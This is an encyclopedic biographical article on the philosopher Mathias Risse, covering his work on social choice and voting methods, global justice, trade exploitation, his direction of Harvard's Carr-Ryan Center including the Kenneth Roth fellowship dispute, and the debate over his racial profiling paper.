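# Mathias Risse, philosopher of global justice and director of Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights

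## Education, early work on group decisions, and academic posts

Mathias Risse is a German-American political philosopher at the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of public policy. He is Berthold Beitz Professor in Human Rights, Global Affairs and Philosophy and directs the school's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights. He has written mostly about justice beyond state borders, at greatest length in *On Global Justice* (2012), and more recently about artificial intelligence. He first worked in a more mathematical field, the study of how a group should reach one decision when its members' views differ.

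### From Bielefeld to Princeton

Risse comes from rural Westphalia. In 1990 he enrolled at the University of Bielefeld to study philosophy and mathematics. He chose mathematics partly because he thought a mathematician would at least find work, he recalled in an interview with Richard Marshall, *Global Justice, Trade and Philosophy ... and Nietzsche Too*. His philosophy teachers were Wolfgang Spohn, an epistemologist and philosopher of science, and Rüdiger Bittner, a moral philosopher and Kant specialist. He was also active in the FDP, Germany's liberal party, and considered a career in politics. At a political seminar, Daniel Diermeier, who had studied in the United States, told him about the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, in whose field he could use his philosophy and mathematics as well as his interest in politics.

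He spent 1993–94 at the University of Pittsburgh, where he studied game theory with Alvin Roth and had his first experience of an American graduate department. The next year he worked with Robert Aumann at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem on the epistemic foundations of game theory, or what players have to know or believe about one another for a given outcome to make sense. Roth and Aumann both later won the Nobel Prize in economics. In 1996 Bielefeld awarded Risse a Diplom in mathematics, roughly a master's degree, for a thesis in game theory. His website lists Joachim Rosenmüller as the supervisor, but his *Curriculum Vitae* lists Aumann.

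By then he was at Princeton, where he took his doctorate in philosophy between 1995 and 2000 under the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey and the philosopher of mathematics Paul Benacerraf. Jeffrey had recently become interested in social choice and game theory himself, and he proposed joint projects to Risse in his first year, which is unusual in philosophy departments. In one of these projects, they worked with Matthias Hild to generalize a theorem of Aumann's. Aumann had proved that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot "agree to disagree", because their current estimates must be equal once those estimates are common knowledge between them.

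### What the dissertation was about

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine several people's preferences or judgments into one group decision. The Marquis de Condorcet described its best-known puzzle in 1785. Suppose Tom ranks three options A, B, C, Dick ranks them C, A, B, and Harry ranks them B, C, A. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so voting on pairs produces a cycle instead of a group ranking.

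Arrow proved in the mid-twentieth century that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), he looked for a method that turns any combination of individual rankings into a group ranking. The method must rank x above y whenever everybody does, and it must not let one person dictate the result. It must also rank x against y only by how people rank those two, a condition called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". No such method exists when there are three or more options. Some political theorists concluded that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea.

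Risse's dissertation, *Majority rule, rights, utilitarianism, and Bayesian group decision theory* (2000), is about a family of problems like this one. In each, a model of rational choice that fits every member of a group must also fit the group itself, whose attitudes must somehow derive from the members' attitudes. Risse asks which reasonable conditions one can place on that derivation without contradiction, and what, if anything, ethics and political philosophy should learn from the answer.

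He examined these questions using three models. In the first, where people only rank their options, he discussed what Arrow's theorem means for democracy, and also Sen's "liberal paradox", a proof that letting individuals decide even a few private matters can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences. In the second, people weigh uncertain prospects by their expected utility. John Harsanyi had proved that if the group also maximizes expected utility and follows its members whenever they all agree, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Others had read this as an argument for utilitarianism, but Risse looked for a more modest role for the theorem within utilitarianism. The final chapters use Bayesian decision theory, in which people also have their own probabilities, so the group has to combine beliefs as well as values. The philosopher Robert Nozick offered to publish the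 dissertation in a series he edited, but Risse preferred to publish the chapters separately in journals.

### Condorcet against Borda

The best-developed of these early arguments concerns majority rule. Risse made it in the journal *Ethics* in 2001 and summed it up in *Democracy and Social Choice* (2003). He argues that majoritarian democracy is conceptually coherent after all, but that several decision methods can be reasonable in the same situation. He calls the second claim the multiplicity thesis. Donald Saari, a mathematician and probably the most determined modern advocate of a rival method, the Borda count, attacked the argument. Risse answered him most fully in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* (2005).

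Condorcet's and Borda's voting methods can pick different winners even in a small election. Suppose three voters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. Condorcet's method compares the candidates two at a time. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so A wins. Under the method of his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. B gets 7 points, A 6 and C 2, so B wins. Condorcet himself came up with an election in which the two methods disagree, according to teaching material from the Mathematical Association of America. It is odd that C affects the Borda result, since no voter prefers C to B. If C dropped out, Borda's count would become a simple majority vote and A would win.

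Pairwise voting can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so Risse defends a refinement that he calls the Condorcet Proposal. For each possible ranking of the candidates, the group counts the votes across all pairs that agree with it, then chooses the ranking with the most. In the five-voter election, the ranking A, B, C gets 11 votes: 3 for A over B, 5 for B over C, and 3 for A over C. Borda's result, B, A, C, gets 10. Several rankings may tie for the most votes, but there is always at least one recommendation.

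The Proposal violates Arrow's independence condition. Risse accepts this and boldly infers that Arrow's theorem does not address majoritarian decision making. Readers who think independence is part of the idea of majority rule will object that he is no longer discussing majority rule. He supports the inference by arguing that familiar arguments for majority rule between two options also apply to the Proposal. One is Condorcet's jury theorem: if voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. When the theorem is extended to several options, the rankings most likely to be correct are exactly those with maximal support. These rankings are also the best compromise in a fairly intuitive sense, since they disagree with the voters' own rankings on the fewest pairs in total.

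But if voters are only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, and the aim is to find the single best candidate instead of the correct order, the Borda winner is most likely to be that candidate. So the jury theorem does not settle the dispute between the two camps.

Saari tried to break the deadlock with a neutral premise, that certain sets of voters cancel one another out and removing them should not change the result. Risse agrees that two voters with exactly opposite rankings are such a set. Saari also included loops of three voters, such as C-B-A, B-A-C and A-C-B, in which every candidate comes first, second and last once each. Adding two of these loops, six voters in all, to the election above raises every Borda score by 6, so B still beats A, 13 to 12. But the six added voters prefer B to A by 4 to 2, which turns A's 3–2 pairwise majority into a 6–5 majority for B. Anyone who accepts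 that these six voters cancel out must therefore reject Condorcet's method.

Risse does not accept this. The six voters cancel out only if the purpose of the vote is, as Borda thought, to measure where candidates stand in people's rankings. If the purpose is to find the ranking with the most support in pairwise votes, six people who split 4 to 2 are not tied, and there is no reason to discard their votes. He thinks every way of looking at the votes depends on some such commitment. He sees the same mistake in much of the literature, where critics reject a method because it produces one strange-looking result or breaks one attractive axiom, without asking whether its defenders have reasons to accept that flaw.

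Risse concludes that neither Borda's supporters nor Condorcet's have an argument that should persuade the other side, although his 2005 paper works out only the half of this claim stated in its title. This is slightly uncomfortable for the five voters, because whichever method they adopt, some of them will lose who would have won under another equally reasonable method.

Borda's defenders can also point out that his count reflects differences in how strongly voters feel, which a head-to-head vote does not. The two voters who put A last also put C between B and A, which suggests that they mind A a good deal, while the three who prefer A put B second. The philosopher Michael Dummett defended the method along these lines. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, later proved that if an observer has no prior reason to treat the options differently, the expected gap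 in how much a voter values x and y is larger when the voter ranks z between them. Maskin therefore relaxes Arrow's independence condition so that the number of options in between may count. He proves that, given a few conditions that nearly every voting method in use satisfies, Borda's count is the only method that meets the relaxed condition.

This argument is stronger than Saari's because most of its premises are mild. The Condorcet Proposal violates the relaxed condition, since moving a third candidate from below two others to above them can reverse the order of those two. But a Condorcet supporter can still deny that intensity should count in an election, or point out that the inference holds only on average, since the three voters who rank A first might loathe B and C about equally. So the disagreement is again about the purpose of the vote, as Risse argued. Still, his opponents have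 made his position harder to defend, and it depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable".

In *Which is better*, Saari (2006) complained that Risse's use of that word lacks substance. He also corrected a technical error in Risse's response to an earlier objection. Saari had objected that pairwise voting treats rational voters whose rankings together form a loop as if each voter's own preferences were circular. One of Risse's replies was that the Borda count is not defined for people with circular preferences, so Borda's defenders could not use them against Condorcet. Saari pointed out that one can compute a Borda score by adding up a candidate's pairwise tallies (B's 7 points above are 2 votes against A plus 5 against C), so the count handles circular preferences and returns a tie. He is right, and Risse's paper describes the count the same way. Risse loses that reply, but the argument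 about purposes does not depend on it.

He kept working in the area for some years and was just as critical of his own side. In *On the Philosophy of Group Decision Methods I* (2008), he found systematic deficiencies in the standard arguments for majority rule. In a research statement, *Research*, he describes another problem that he considers open. A hiring committee could drop rankings and have each member give every applicant between 0 and 100 points. The arguments for Condorcet and Borda don't help determine whether that procedure is better, because both sides assume that rankings are the right input.

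### Yale, Harvard and the move to global justice

In early 2000 Risse gave a talk on majority rule and Condorcet at seven North American universities as a job candidate. One was Yale, where he became an assistant professor of philosophy that year. He moved to the Harvard Kennedy School in 2002 and became associate professor in 2005 and full professor in 2010. He was Lucius N. Littauer Professor of Philosophy and Public Administration from 2018 to 2021 and has held the Beitz chair since 2021. He has also directed the human rights center since 2018.

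He has also been affiliated with Harvard's ethics center, now the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, since a faculty fellowship there in 2003–04. He joined its faculty committee in 2014 and, according to the center's profile *Mathias Risse*, still sits on it. He was the center's co-director of graduate studies for about a decade and formerly ran its Program on the Ethics of Emerging Technologies.

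Risse's change of subject began at Yale. He told Marshall that he made the change because he disagreed with the work of Thomas Pogge, another German philosopher with an American career. Pogge argued that rich countries not only fail to help the world's poor but also harm them by upholding international rules that keep them poor. In December 2003 Risse spoke at a session on Pogge's book *World Poverty and Human Rights*, under the title "Do We Harm the Global Poor?", and in 2005 he published three papers on what the global poor can claim and from whom. The dispute is about distributive justice, which concerns who is entitled to what share of goods, opportunities and burdens. Philosophers had mostly discussed such shares among the citizens of one country, but Pogge and Risse were arguing about people who may have no government in common, and about whether the better-off among them owe the others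 assistance or compensation for a wrong.

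## Books on global justice, trade and the concept of justice, 2002 to 2020

The disagreement with Pogge rested on a more basic question, whether distributive justice applies only among people who share a state or among all human beings. Statists limit it to people who share a state, usually arguing that fellow citizens cooperate unusually closely or that one government can coerce them all. Globalists reply that it applies to everyone because a political and economic order now connects all people. Nonrelationists think it would apply to all human beings even if they had nothing to do with one another, and that globalization has only made this easier to notice.

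Risse told Marshall that he finds all of these positions too crude. Governments now settle a great deal through bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), so he thinks it would be odd if questions of distributive justice stopped at the border, or if everything citizens do together in a state made no difference to what they owe one another. He therefore rejects the camps' shared assumption that justice has a single basis. He calls the feature of a population that makes principles of distributive justice apply within it a ground of justice. He thinks there are several grounds, each with its own principles, and that the most egalitarian principles hold only within states. Risse set out this view, which he calls pluralist internationalism, in *On Global Justice* (2012). In the same year he published *Global Political Philosophy*, an introduction to political philosophy from a global standpoint.

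### Five grounds and their principles

| Ground of justice | What justice requires |
|---|---|
| Shared membership in a state | John Rawls's two principles, or something like them |
| Common humanity | Everyone has enough of what human rights protect to lead a distinctively human life |
| Collective ownership of the earth | Everyone can use the earth's original resources and spaces to meet basic needs, or lives under a property system that offers the same opportunity |
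| Membership in world society | Everyone has enough to enjoy the human rights that come with belonging to the global order |
| Subjection to the global trade regime | States' gains from trade do not come from exploitation |

Common humanity and ownership of the earth connect people who may never have dealt with one another. Risse thinks these two grounds support only modest claims. In *Response to Arneson, de Bres, and Stilz* (2014), he lists these claims as basic security, subsistence and the opportunity to meet basic needs, and denies that a rise or fall in someone's welfare is by itself a matter of justice. Larger claims arise when people share practices that shape who they are, what they can do and what they possess.

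World society is the least familiar item in the table. Many philosophers take human rights to be rights that people hold simply because they are human. Risse asks which rights the whole world is responsible for securing, and he thinks a right can qualify in several ways. Slavery is one example. People have a claim against their own state to protection from it, even when the owner treats slaves well. But traffickers work across borders, so a country that ignores slavery abroad will probably end up with more slaves at home. Every country therefore has a stake in stopping it, and Risse concludes that there is a human right against slavery in any form. It is a little strange that this right should depend on trafficking routes, since without them the argument would give victims a claim only against their own government.

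### Why the state is special

John Rawls, the American philosopher whose work made distributive justice central to the field, asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would occupy in it. He called this imagined situation the original position. His first principle gives each person the same claim to a fully adequate set of basic liberties, compatible with the same liberties for everyone else. His second allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to offices and positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. This last condition is called the "difference principle". It permits a surgeon's high salary, for example, only if no other workable arrangement would leave the worst-off better off.

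Risse appeals to both coercion and cooperation to confine these principles to states, as Barry (2014) explains in a review also titled *On Global Justice*. Risse accepts that international organizations coerce people too, but a state has "unmediated access to bodies and assets", so it can jail a citizen or empty a bank account without asking another authority. The people it coerces also depend on one another's cooperation for the goods that concern Rawls, such as rights, opportunities and income. Because citizens are alike in both respects, Risse takes an equal division of those goods as the default.

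Barry objects that this may show only that life in a state is sufficient, but not necessary, to call for egalitarian principles. Rules about property and borders also shape people's lives from birth, and armed officials enforce them. Barry suspects that Risse sets a high threshold because he regards egalitarian principles as especially demanding, but a system without them places heavy demands on the people who end up at the bottom. The difference principle also doesn't take away what people already own, since it guides the choice of the rules that determine who owns what. Barry doesn't claim to have proved that justice requires global equality, but his objection leaves Risse needing a better reason for the threshold.

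Risse accepts that global institutions could one day resemble today's states closely enough for the difference principle to apply globally. He thinks nobody should work toward such institutions now, even step by step, because nobody understands a world without states well enough to know what to aim for.

Risse's ranking of the principles favors the state less than one might expect. Farrelly (2013), in *Commentary on Part 3*, quotes it from near the end of the book. An adequate set of basic liberties within each state comes first, then human rights and access to the earth's resources for everyone, then a *fully* adequate set of liberties within each state, followed by Rawls's second principle. So a rich country may not neglect the basic needs of foreigners in order to perfect equality among its citizens.

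Farrelly doubts that a philosopher should rank principles for seven billion people at all, because he thinks the hard problems are practical and political. The human rights lawyer Conor Gearty was blunter in Times Higher Education, asking what difference another set of "self-contained right answers" could make. He also found the prose laborious. Risse answered that most newspaper readers sometimes wonder whether their country should admit more immigrants or who should pay for climate change. He argued that anyone who then asks whether their answers fit together is already thinking about global justice.

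### Who owns the earth?

The most distinctive part of the theory is common ownership of the earth. In the seventeenth century, European writers started from the biblical account that God gave the earth to humankind in common, and argued about what followed for owning the sea or claiming territory. They were mostly trying to settle the terms of colonial expansion. Risse takes his version from one of them, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, but drops the colonial purpose and the premise that God gave the earth to humankind. Grotius thought reason alone could establish that the earth was held in common.

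Risse argues that each person has a natural right, one that does not depend on any law, to use the earth's resources and spaces to meet basic needs. His premises are that people need these resources and spaces to survive and to do anything else, that meeting basic needs matters morally and more than any environmental value, and that nobody can claim the resources as an accomplishment, since nobody made them. Under this right, others must not interfere with such use, and no institution may take the right away.

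The right is limited. If a family fences off more land than it needs to feed itself, others do it no wrong by taking the surplus, though the family may try to keep them out. Property laws may later give people much more than the original right did, as long as everyone can still meet their basic needs, for example by earning a steady wage as a tenant without land.

Risse considers two more generous alternatives to common ownership of the earth. Under equal division, each person has a claim to an equal share of its resources. Risse rejects this because it requires a common measure of what different resources are worth, and he thinks there isn't one. Under joint ownership, people manage the earth together. If everyone must consent to every use, a hungry person would need all of humanity's permission to eat. In a more sensible version, joint owners agree on general rules in something like Rawls's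 original position. Risse thinks they would agree on the rules of common ownership.

Risse tests the idea on an imaginary case in which the population of the United States has shrunk to two people, who can still keep everyone else out with electronic equipment. He says they should surely let others in. If so, a group's control of its territory is open to moral question, and we need a theory of who may claim which parts of the earth.

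Risse's own theory requires surprisingly little of the two Americans. Outsiders who cannot meet their basic needs where they live would have a claim to enter. But according to Barry, Risse thinks that if the two turned away millions of others who can feed and house themselves and not much more, they would be acting unreasonably but not unjustly. Justice is only the most stringent part of what Risse calls "demands of reasonable conduct". Likewise, a real country that underuses its land and resources should admit people from countries that overuse theirs, as a matter of reasonable conduct rather than justice.

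Barry finds these rights too limited, and suggests that readers who agree should reconsider the rival views. His criticism seems right, because the example relies on the intuition that two people may not keep half a continent to themselves, and Risse's principle lets them do so as long as nobody outside is destitute. But Barry rejects Malcolm Bull's complaint in the *London Review of Books* that Risse would leave the world much as it is. Under Risse's view, many poor people would gain a right to migrate, and every state would have to meet something like Rawls's principles at home.

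Barry's other objection is that saying one country "underuses" its resources and another overuses its own requires at least a rough idea of what those resources are worth. If a rough measure is good enough for that, it should be good enough for equal shares. Abizadeh (2013), in *A Critique of the “Common Ownership of the Earth” Thesis*, adds that a believer in equal division need not be able to rank every possible distribution. They need only see, in many cases, that one is more equal than another, which would be easy if two people had the whole United States.

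Risse replied to Abizadeh that the problem was the absence of the necessary measure, not a lack of precision. Without that measure, he held, no argument from natural rights, which every reasonable person should be able to accept, can support equal division. This answers Abizadeh better than it answers Barry, because if no such measure exists, it is unclear what a government would be estimating when it asked whether its land was underused. Risse could perhaps say that a rough estimate is enough for reasonable conduct but not for a natural right. Most of his case for open borders would then rest on demands of reasonable conduct, which are weaker than natural rights.

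Both critics also defend joint ownership. Barry points out that the residents of a cooperative apartment building own it jointly and still let an elected board make most decisions. Joint owners in an original position would surely want protection against a few people taking nearly everything, as well as a guarantee of their basic needs. Abizadeh thinks they would insist on fair shares because they are equals as owners. Risse complained that Abizadeh had ignored his actual argument, which concerns what permissions to take resources it would be reasonable both to give and to receive. He conceded that this argument might fail. But even on that test, it is not obvious why an owner would let others take vast amounts in return for so little.

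Abizadeh's most radical claim is that Risse has not described ownership. Owners can normally keep others out or charge them rent. Risse's co-owners can only use what they need and may not stop one another from doing the same, so they can exclude only animals and plants. Abizadeh thinks it would be simpler to say that nobody naturally owns the earth, and that any system of property is unjust if it prevents people from meeting their basic needs.

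Risse agrees that one could put it that way, but gives three reasons for speaking of ownership. First, humanity now faces problems, such as climate change, that concern the planet as a whole. Second, claims based on need are often vague, and it helps to add that what people need is something nobody made. Third, ownership matters so much to people that one should ask what justifies it before any law exists. He says that ownership does not involve exclusion when the owner is humanity as a whole.

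These are good reasons to use the language of ownership, but they do not show that his premises lead to ownership, and Abizadeh seems to be right on that point. In *On Collective Ownership of the Earth* (2014), the political theorist Anna Stilz asks whether humanity also owns a house that belongs to somebody under New Jersey law. She thinks the word "ownership" fits the original right to use the earth, which is a weak kind of property, but becomes confusing once there are property laws. Little of what Risse says about immigration depends on the word, however.

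Risse also applied Grotius's case against owning the sea to ideas. Grotius had argued that one person's use of the sea leaves it available to everyone else, that all benefit from keeping it common, and that nobody can occupy it. Farrelly objects that a patent differs from ownership of land or water because it only lets the holder stop others from making or selling something, typically for 20 years. Whether everyone would be better off without patents depends on how much research companies would still do. Risse accepts that his theory cannot determine how long a patent should last. But he thinks it establishes that fair compensation and incentives are the only good reasons for granting one, so inventors cannot claim unlimited rights just because the idea was theirs. He later extended this reasoning to data.

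### Exploitation in trade

Risse felt that he had not said enough about trade in 2012, and he returned to it with the philosopher Gabriel Wollner. In *On Trade Justice*, Risse and Wollner (2019) make exploitation the central idea. They define exploitation as unfairness through power, and exploitation in trade as a failure of reciprocity caused by power. One side contributes to a joint undertaking and bears costs for it, and the other gives too little back because its power lets it.

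They prefer this standard to several others because exploitation explains what can be wrong with a deal that both sides accept and profit from. A factory might pay its workers more than they earned before it opened and still exploit them, if the owners use their stronger position to keep wages far below what the work contributes. Others think trade raises no moral questions because it takes place between consenting adults. John Stuart Mill valued it as a means to general happiness, and the philosopher Aaron James thinks justice in trade is about how countries divide the gains they create together.

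States have the heaviest duties because they have the most power. They ought to set up an international organization devoted to trade justice, and since the WTO already exists, Risse and Wollner want to reform it. In their view, developing countries have obeyed its rules and made concessions without getting enough in return, so the organization should make human rights and development part of its mandate.

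Risse and Wollner hold that firms must not exploit their employees and usually cannot disclaim responsibility for wrongs committed by their suppliers and subcontractors. Firms may cooperate with authoritarian governments only in very limited circumstances. Moving a factory can be exploitative and still be justified on balance, which they think is more likely when the firm moves from a rich country to a poor one than from one poor country to another. More generally, they tolerate some exploitation for a time if it is a step toward a more just world, but they offer no general rule for weighing one ground of justice against another.

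In *Freedom and Justice in Trade Governance*, Goff imagines a trade regime whose procedures are perfectly fair but whose members cooperate so little that nobody gains much. No state exploits another, but poor countries stay poor. Goff concludes that non-exploitation can only supplement other principles of justice. Risse and Wollner can reply that they do have other principles, since human rights require institutions that promote development. That defends their wider theory, but the principle they devised for trade still does not cover one of the main ways a trade system can fail. Goff thinks this failure is also the more likely one at present, since many governments no longer seem convinced that cooperating on trade is worthwhile.

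Suttle (2021), in *On Trade Justice, Power and Institutions*, asks why the trade *regime* should matter. Risse and Wollner criticize Nike for paying workers in different places very different wages. If that is exploitation, Nike could stop it whether or not the WTO existed, and it would presumably be wrong either way. Risse's argument about the state avoids this problem because the state's coercion itself needs a justification, which equal treatment provides. Suttle finds no similar step from being subject to trade rules to a duty not to exploit. This objection is more serious than Goff's. Exploitation may be just as wrong as Risse and Wollner say, but without that step it is doubtful that the trade regime is a separate ground of justice.

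### What justice is about

The theory of several grounds left Risse asking whether people in different cultures share one idea of distributive justice, or whether talk of global justice amounts to "us" talking about "them". In *On Justice*, Risse (2020) answers that a single concern lies behind the perennial quest for justice. That concern is to make sure that each individual has an appropriate place in what human beings, unlike any other species, can build, produce and maintain together, and receives appropriate respect for being able to hold such a place.

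After some chapters on the role of political philosophers and whether they can think globally, *On Justice* turns to history. Risse argues that people's genetic make-up leads them to care about their place in what they produce together, and he traces this concern from antiquity to the present. Societies understood it very differently and usually confined it to their own members, but over the centuries they applied it to more people and more subjects. The modern notion of social justice emerged in the eighteenth century and that of global justice in the twentieth. Risse presents pluralist internationalism as the next plausible step. He acknowledges that this history was uneven, and calls the central position of distributive justice in political philosophy a historical anomaly.

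In the last, analytical part, he asks what kind of thing justice is, why its demands are more stringent than other moral demands, what grounds of justice are, and who has which duties. He needs this part because, as he acknowledges, a history of how people came to think about justice cannot show that they ended up with the right view. He told Marshall that to a trained philosopher the project would sound "somewhere between highly ambitious and rather misguided". A more specific worry is that the definition is very broad. A statist could agree that everyone should have an appropriate place in what people produce together, and add that this place is in one's own country.

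J. E. Herbel, reviewing the book in *Choice*, called it "an invaluable resource" for readers who wonder whether one idea of justice could hold across traditions and societies. *Choice* named it an Outstanding Academic Title for 2021.

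## Director of Harvard's human rights center since 2018

In 2018, Harvard Kennedy School announced that Risse would become faculty director of its human rights center. The school's dean, Douglas Elmendorf, cited his teaching and research on global justice. The books on trade and on the concept of justice were still unpublished at the time.

Greg Carr, a graduate of the school, provided the center's initial endowment in 1999. Michael Ignatieff, who later went into Canadian politics, was its founding director. Samantha Power, later the US ambassador to the United Nations, was the founding executive director, and her book on American responses to genocide, *A Problem from Hell*, came out of the center's early research. According to its own history, the center spent its first decade largely on genocide, counter-insurgency and when outsiders should intervene in a country. Risse, a philosopher,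 had a very different background from his predecessor, Douglas Johnson, who had spent 24 years running an organization for torture victims.

As faculty director, Risse leads the center with an executive director, first Sushma Raman and, since February 2023, Maggie Gates. He can start programs and propose fellows, but the dean's office must approve the fellows.

### Programs and a new name

In Risse's first year as director, the center marked the seventieth anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by choosing new subjects, including nonviolent movements, rights and responsibilities in the United States, and the effect of technology on human rights. Risse launched the Technology and Human Rights Program, with a fellowship and a series of online talks about the long-term effects of AI. In 2020 the center added a Racial Justice Program, which brings in a group of fellows each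 year.

The center started two more programs in 2024. Timothy Patrick McCarthy and Diego Garcia Blum lead one on the human rights of LGBTQI+ people worldwide. The other was a fellowship called "Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?", which Risse directed with Shoshana Zuboff. She popularized the term "surveillance capitalism" for businesses that profit from collecting data on people's behavior and predicting what they will do.

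In 2025 the center launched a fellowship on human rights and US foreign policy. (One Harvard Kennedy School article dates the launch to July 2026, which must be an error, since the article also says the first fellows were in residence in 2025–26.) Three of the first four fellows had been special envoys or representatives at the State Department, for labor, racial equity and LGBTQI+ rights. The fourth, Maggie Dougherty, had served on the National Security Council and advised Nikki Haley and Marco Rubio, both Republicans.

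Risse wanted future policymakers to understand that human rights "are not optional", according to the Harvard Gazette's *The Carr-Ryan Center launches fellowship on human rights and U.S. foreign policy*. He called them essential to national security, global stability and democratic identity. This is mostly an appeal to American interests, and it would commit a government to less than his philosophy does, which holds that people have a claim to their human rights whether or not anyone else's security depends on them. The appeal to interests is probably more persuasive to future policymakers. At a public discussion with the other fellows, Dougherty said that foreign politicians had told her they did not want to end up under American human rights sanctions.

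Also in 2025, Vincent Ryan and his Schooner Foundation gave the center $10 million, and the school renamed it the Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights. Ryan had supported the center from the start and chaired its advisory board when Risse became director.

### The Kenneth Roth fellowship

In April 2022 Kenneth Roth announced that he would step down as head of Human Rights Watch, and the center invited him to be a fellow. Roth agreed in June, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Human Rights Watch Head Says Harvard Kennedy School Dean Blocked Fellowship*. The center sent the proposal to Dean Elmendorf for approval, and he talked to Roth and then turned it down. Risse argued for the appointment over several rounds of discussion, without success, and then had to explain the decision to Roth.

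Few outsiders knew of this until January 2023, when the journalist Michael Massing reported it in *The Nation*. Massing and Roth blamed the influence of donors and the school's ties to Israel. Human Rights Watch had strongly criticized Israel's treatment of Palestinians. The school's spokesman said only that Elmendorf had assessed what Roth could contribute. Kathryn Sikkink, a professor of human rights policy at the school, told the Associated Press that Elmendorf had said the school would not approve the fellowship because it considered Roth and his organization to have "an anti-Israel bias". Human Rights Watch (2023) quoted her account in an open letter to Harvard's president.

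Risse confirmed Massing's report of the veto. In an email to the center's affiliates, quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Hundreds Call for Resignation of Harvard Kennedy School Dean*, he wrote that they had proposed Roth "not expecting any difficulties". He called his conversation with Roth "one of the lowest moments in my professional life" and said that he stood by the invitation without qualification. By then 360 Harvard affiliates had signed a letter demanding that Elmendorf resign. Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard, also criticized the veto. Gerald Steinberg, founder of the Israeli watchdog group NGO Monitor, defended the decision, saying that Roth had led activists in "demonizing Israel" and that the dean was right not to be fooled.

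At a meeting on January 17 the school's faculty supported Roth "pretty much unanimously", Risse told The Harvard Crimson (2023). Two days later Elmendorf announced that he had made an error. In his statement, which Harvard Magazine printed, he denied that donors had influenced him or that he had meant to limit debate about human rights in any country. He also promised a new process for choosing fellows that would give the faculty more say. Risse credited his colleagues with changing the dean's mind, and Roth accepted the fellowship. Roth still wanted to know who had influenced the original decision and worried about less famous critics of Israel, who could not have raised such an outcry.

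None of these accounts proves that a donor intervened. Sikkink's is harder to dismiss, because she reported what Elmendorf had told her and he did not address it in his statement. Her account and his statement could both be true if he considered Roth biased and thought he therefore had less to contribute. Even then, Elmendorf would have rejected Roth at least partly for his views on Israel, which is what most of the critics objected to.

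### The paper on racial profiling

Some students objected to Risse's appointment because of *Racial Profiling*, a 2004 paper in which he and Richard Zeckhauser, a Kennedy School colleague, argued that the police may sometimes use race in deciding whom to stop and search. In a Gallup poll that year, 67% of Americans rejected any use of race to predict crime when officers choose which drivers to pull over. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who cites the poll, calls the paper one of the most cited on the subject.

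Risse and Zeckhauser assume that members of some racial groups are significantly more likely to commit certain crimes, and that searching those groups more often prevents more crime than other measures that cost as much and disrupt as many lives. They say profiling has no justification if either assumption is false. They also condemn police abuse and searching a group more often than helps the investigation, but they treat both as separate from profiling.

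Risse and Zeckhauser illustrate the reasoning with a crime where eyewitness accounts suggest a 60% chance that a black man did it. If black men make up 25% of the population, a randomly chosen black man is 2.4 times as likely to be guilty as a randomly chosen resident (60 divided by 25), which by their reasoning is a reason to search black men first. But in routine policing they would have the police sometimes search other people too, because people who know they will never be searched get a "free crime".

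The legal scholar Randall Kennedy had argued that profiling does more harm than good once one counts the resentment it causes and the trust in the police that it destroys. Risse and Zeckhauser reply that most of this harm is "expressive", meaning that it stems mainly from harm done by other practices. They think that nobody would much mind the police using race as a clue in a society like the United States but without racism, and that black Americans would be only slightly better off if a court banned profiling and nothing else changed. They conclude that one should count only the harm that profiling adds, which they think is modest. Their argument might support searches for contraband in certain neighborhoods, but they doubt that it supports drug searches on the New Jersey Turnpike, which seem unlikely to reduce the drug trade by much.

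They use the same idea to deny that profiling is wrongful discrimination. On their main definition, a practice is wrongfully discriminatory if it is meant to keep one group oppressed or has that effect. They think profiling depends on existing oppression without contributing to it.

The political philosopher Annabelle Lever rejected this in *Why racial profiling is hard to justify* (2005). She argued that they underestimate the harm by attributing too much of it to background racism and by forgetting that such racism makes even a small additional burden harder to bear and to justify. She thought profiling might be acceptable as an extraordinary measure, with special regulation and compensation, but not as normal police work.

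Risse defended the paper's central arguments in a reply, and Lever (2007) conceded that she had misread one of them. She had thought that he and Zeckhauser needed to show that profiling isn't racist, but they allow that profiling may be a large part of American racism and still be justified, because victims of crime have claims too. Lever found this a strange way to promote racial justice. She argued that if the police were mainly worried about black victims of crime, they would concentrate on black people as potential victims rather than as suspects.

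Lever also thought that profiling adds to racism because it encourages people to think of crime as black, keeps black people out of white neighborhoods and probably discourages them from joining the police. Risse had suggested that white people would not mind being profiled, which would show that the problem is racism, not profiling. Lever answered that white people may not mind being classed as white, but they might well mind being classed as members of a group that the police consider especially prone to crime.

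Lever's argument is stronger, and one of Risse and Zeckhauser's examples supports it. They say that a neo-Nazi march through a neighborhood of Holocaust survivors does expressive harm because the pain stems from what the Nazis did earlier. But stopping the march would spare the survivors a great deal of pain, so an expressive harm can be large. To show that profiling adds little harm, they are left with an imagined ban on profiling, whose effect they admit is conjecture. If Lever is right that profiling makes racism worse, their argument about discrimination also fails.

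The first assumption, that race and crime are linked, caused the most anger at Harvard. In 2019 Kennedy School students attacked it in "Institutional Racism Lives at HKS", an article in the school's newspaper, The Citizen. They called the link a racist lie and pointed out that crime statistics are distorted because the police target black people. Risse and Zeckhauser had presented the link as an assumption, and said in the abstract of their 2003 working paper that it "may well" be false. They cited a newspaper report that police in Massachusetts searched black and Hispanic drivers' cars far more often, although searches of white drivers more often led to drug charges. They wrote that if white drivers really were more likely to carry drugs, profiling should target whites. But the students' reading had some basis, because elsewhere in the paper Risse and Zeckhauser referred to minorities' "disproportionate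 tendency" to commit crimes as if it were established, and suggested that discrimination partly explains it.

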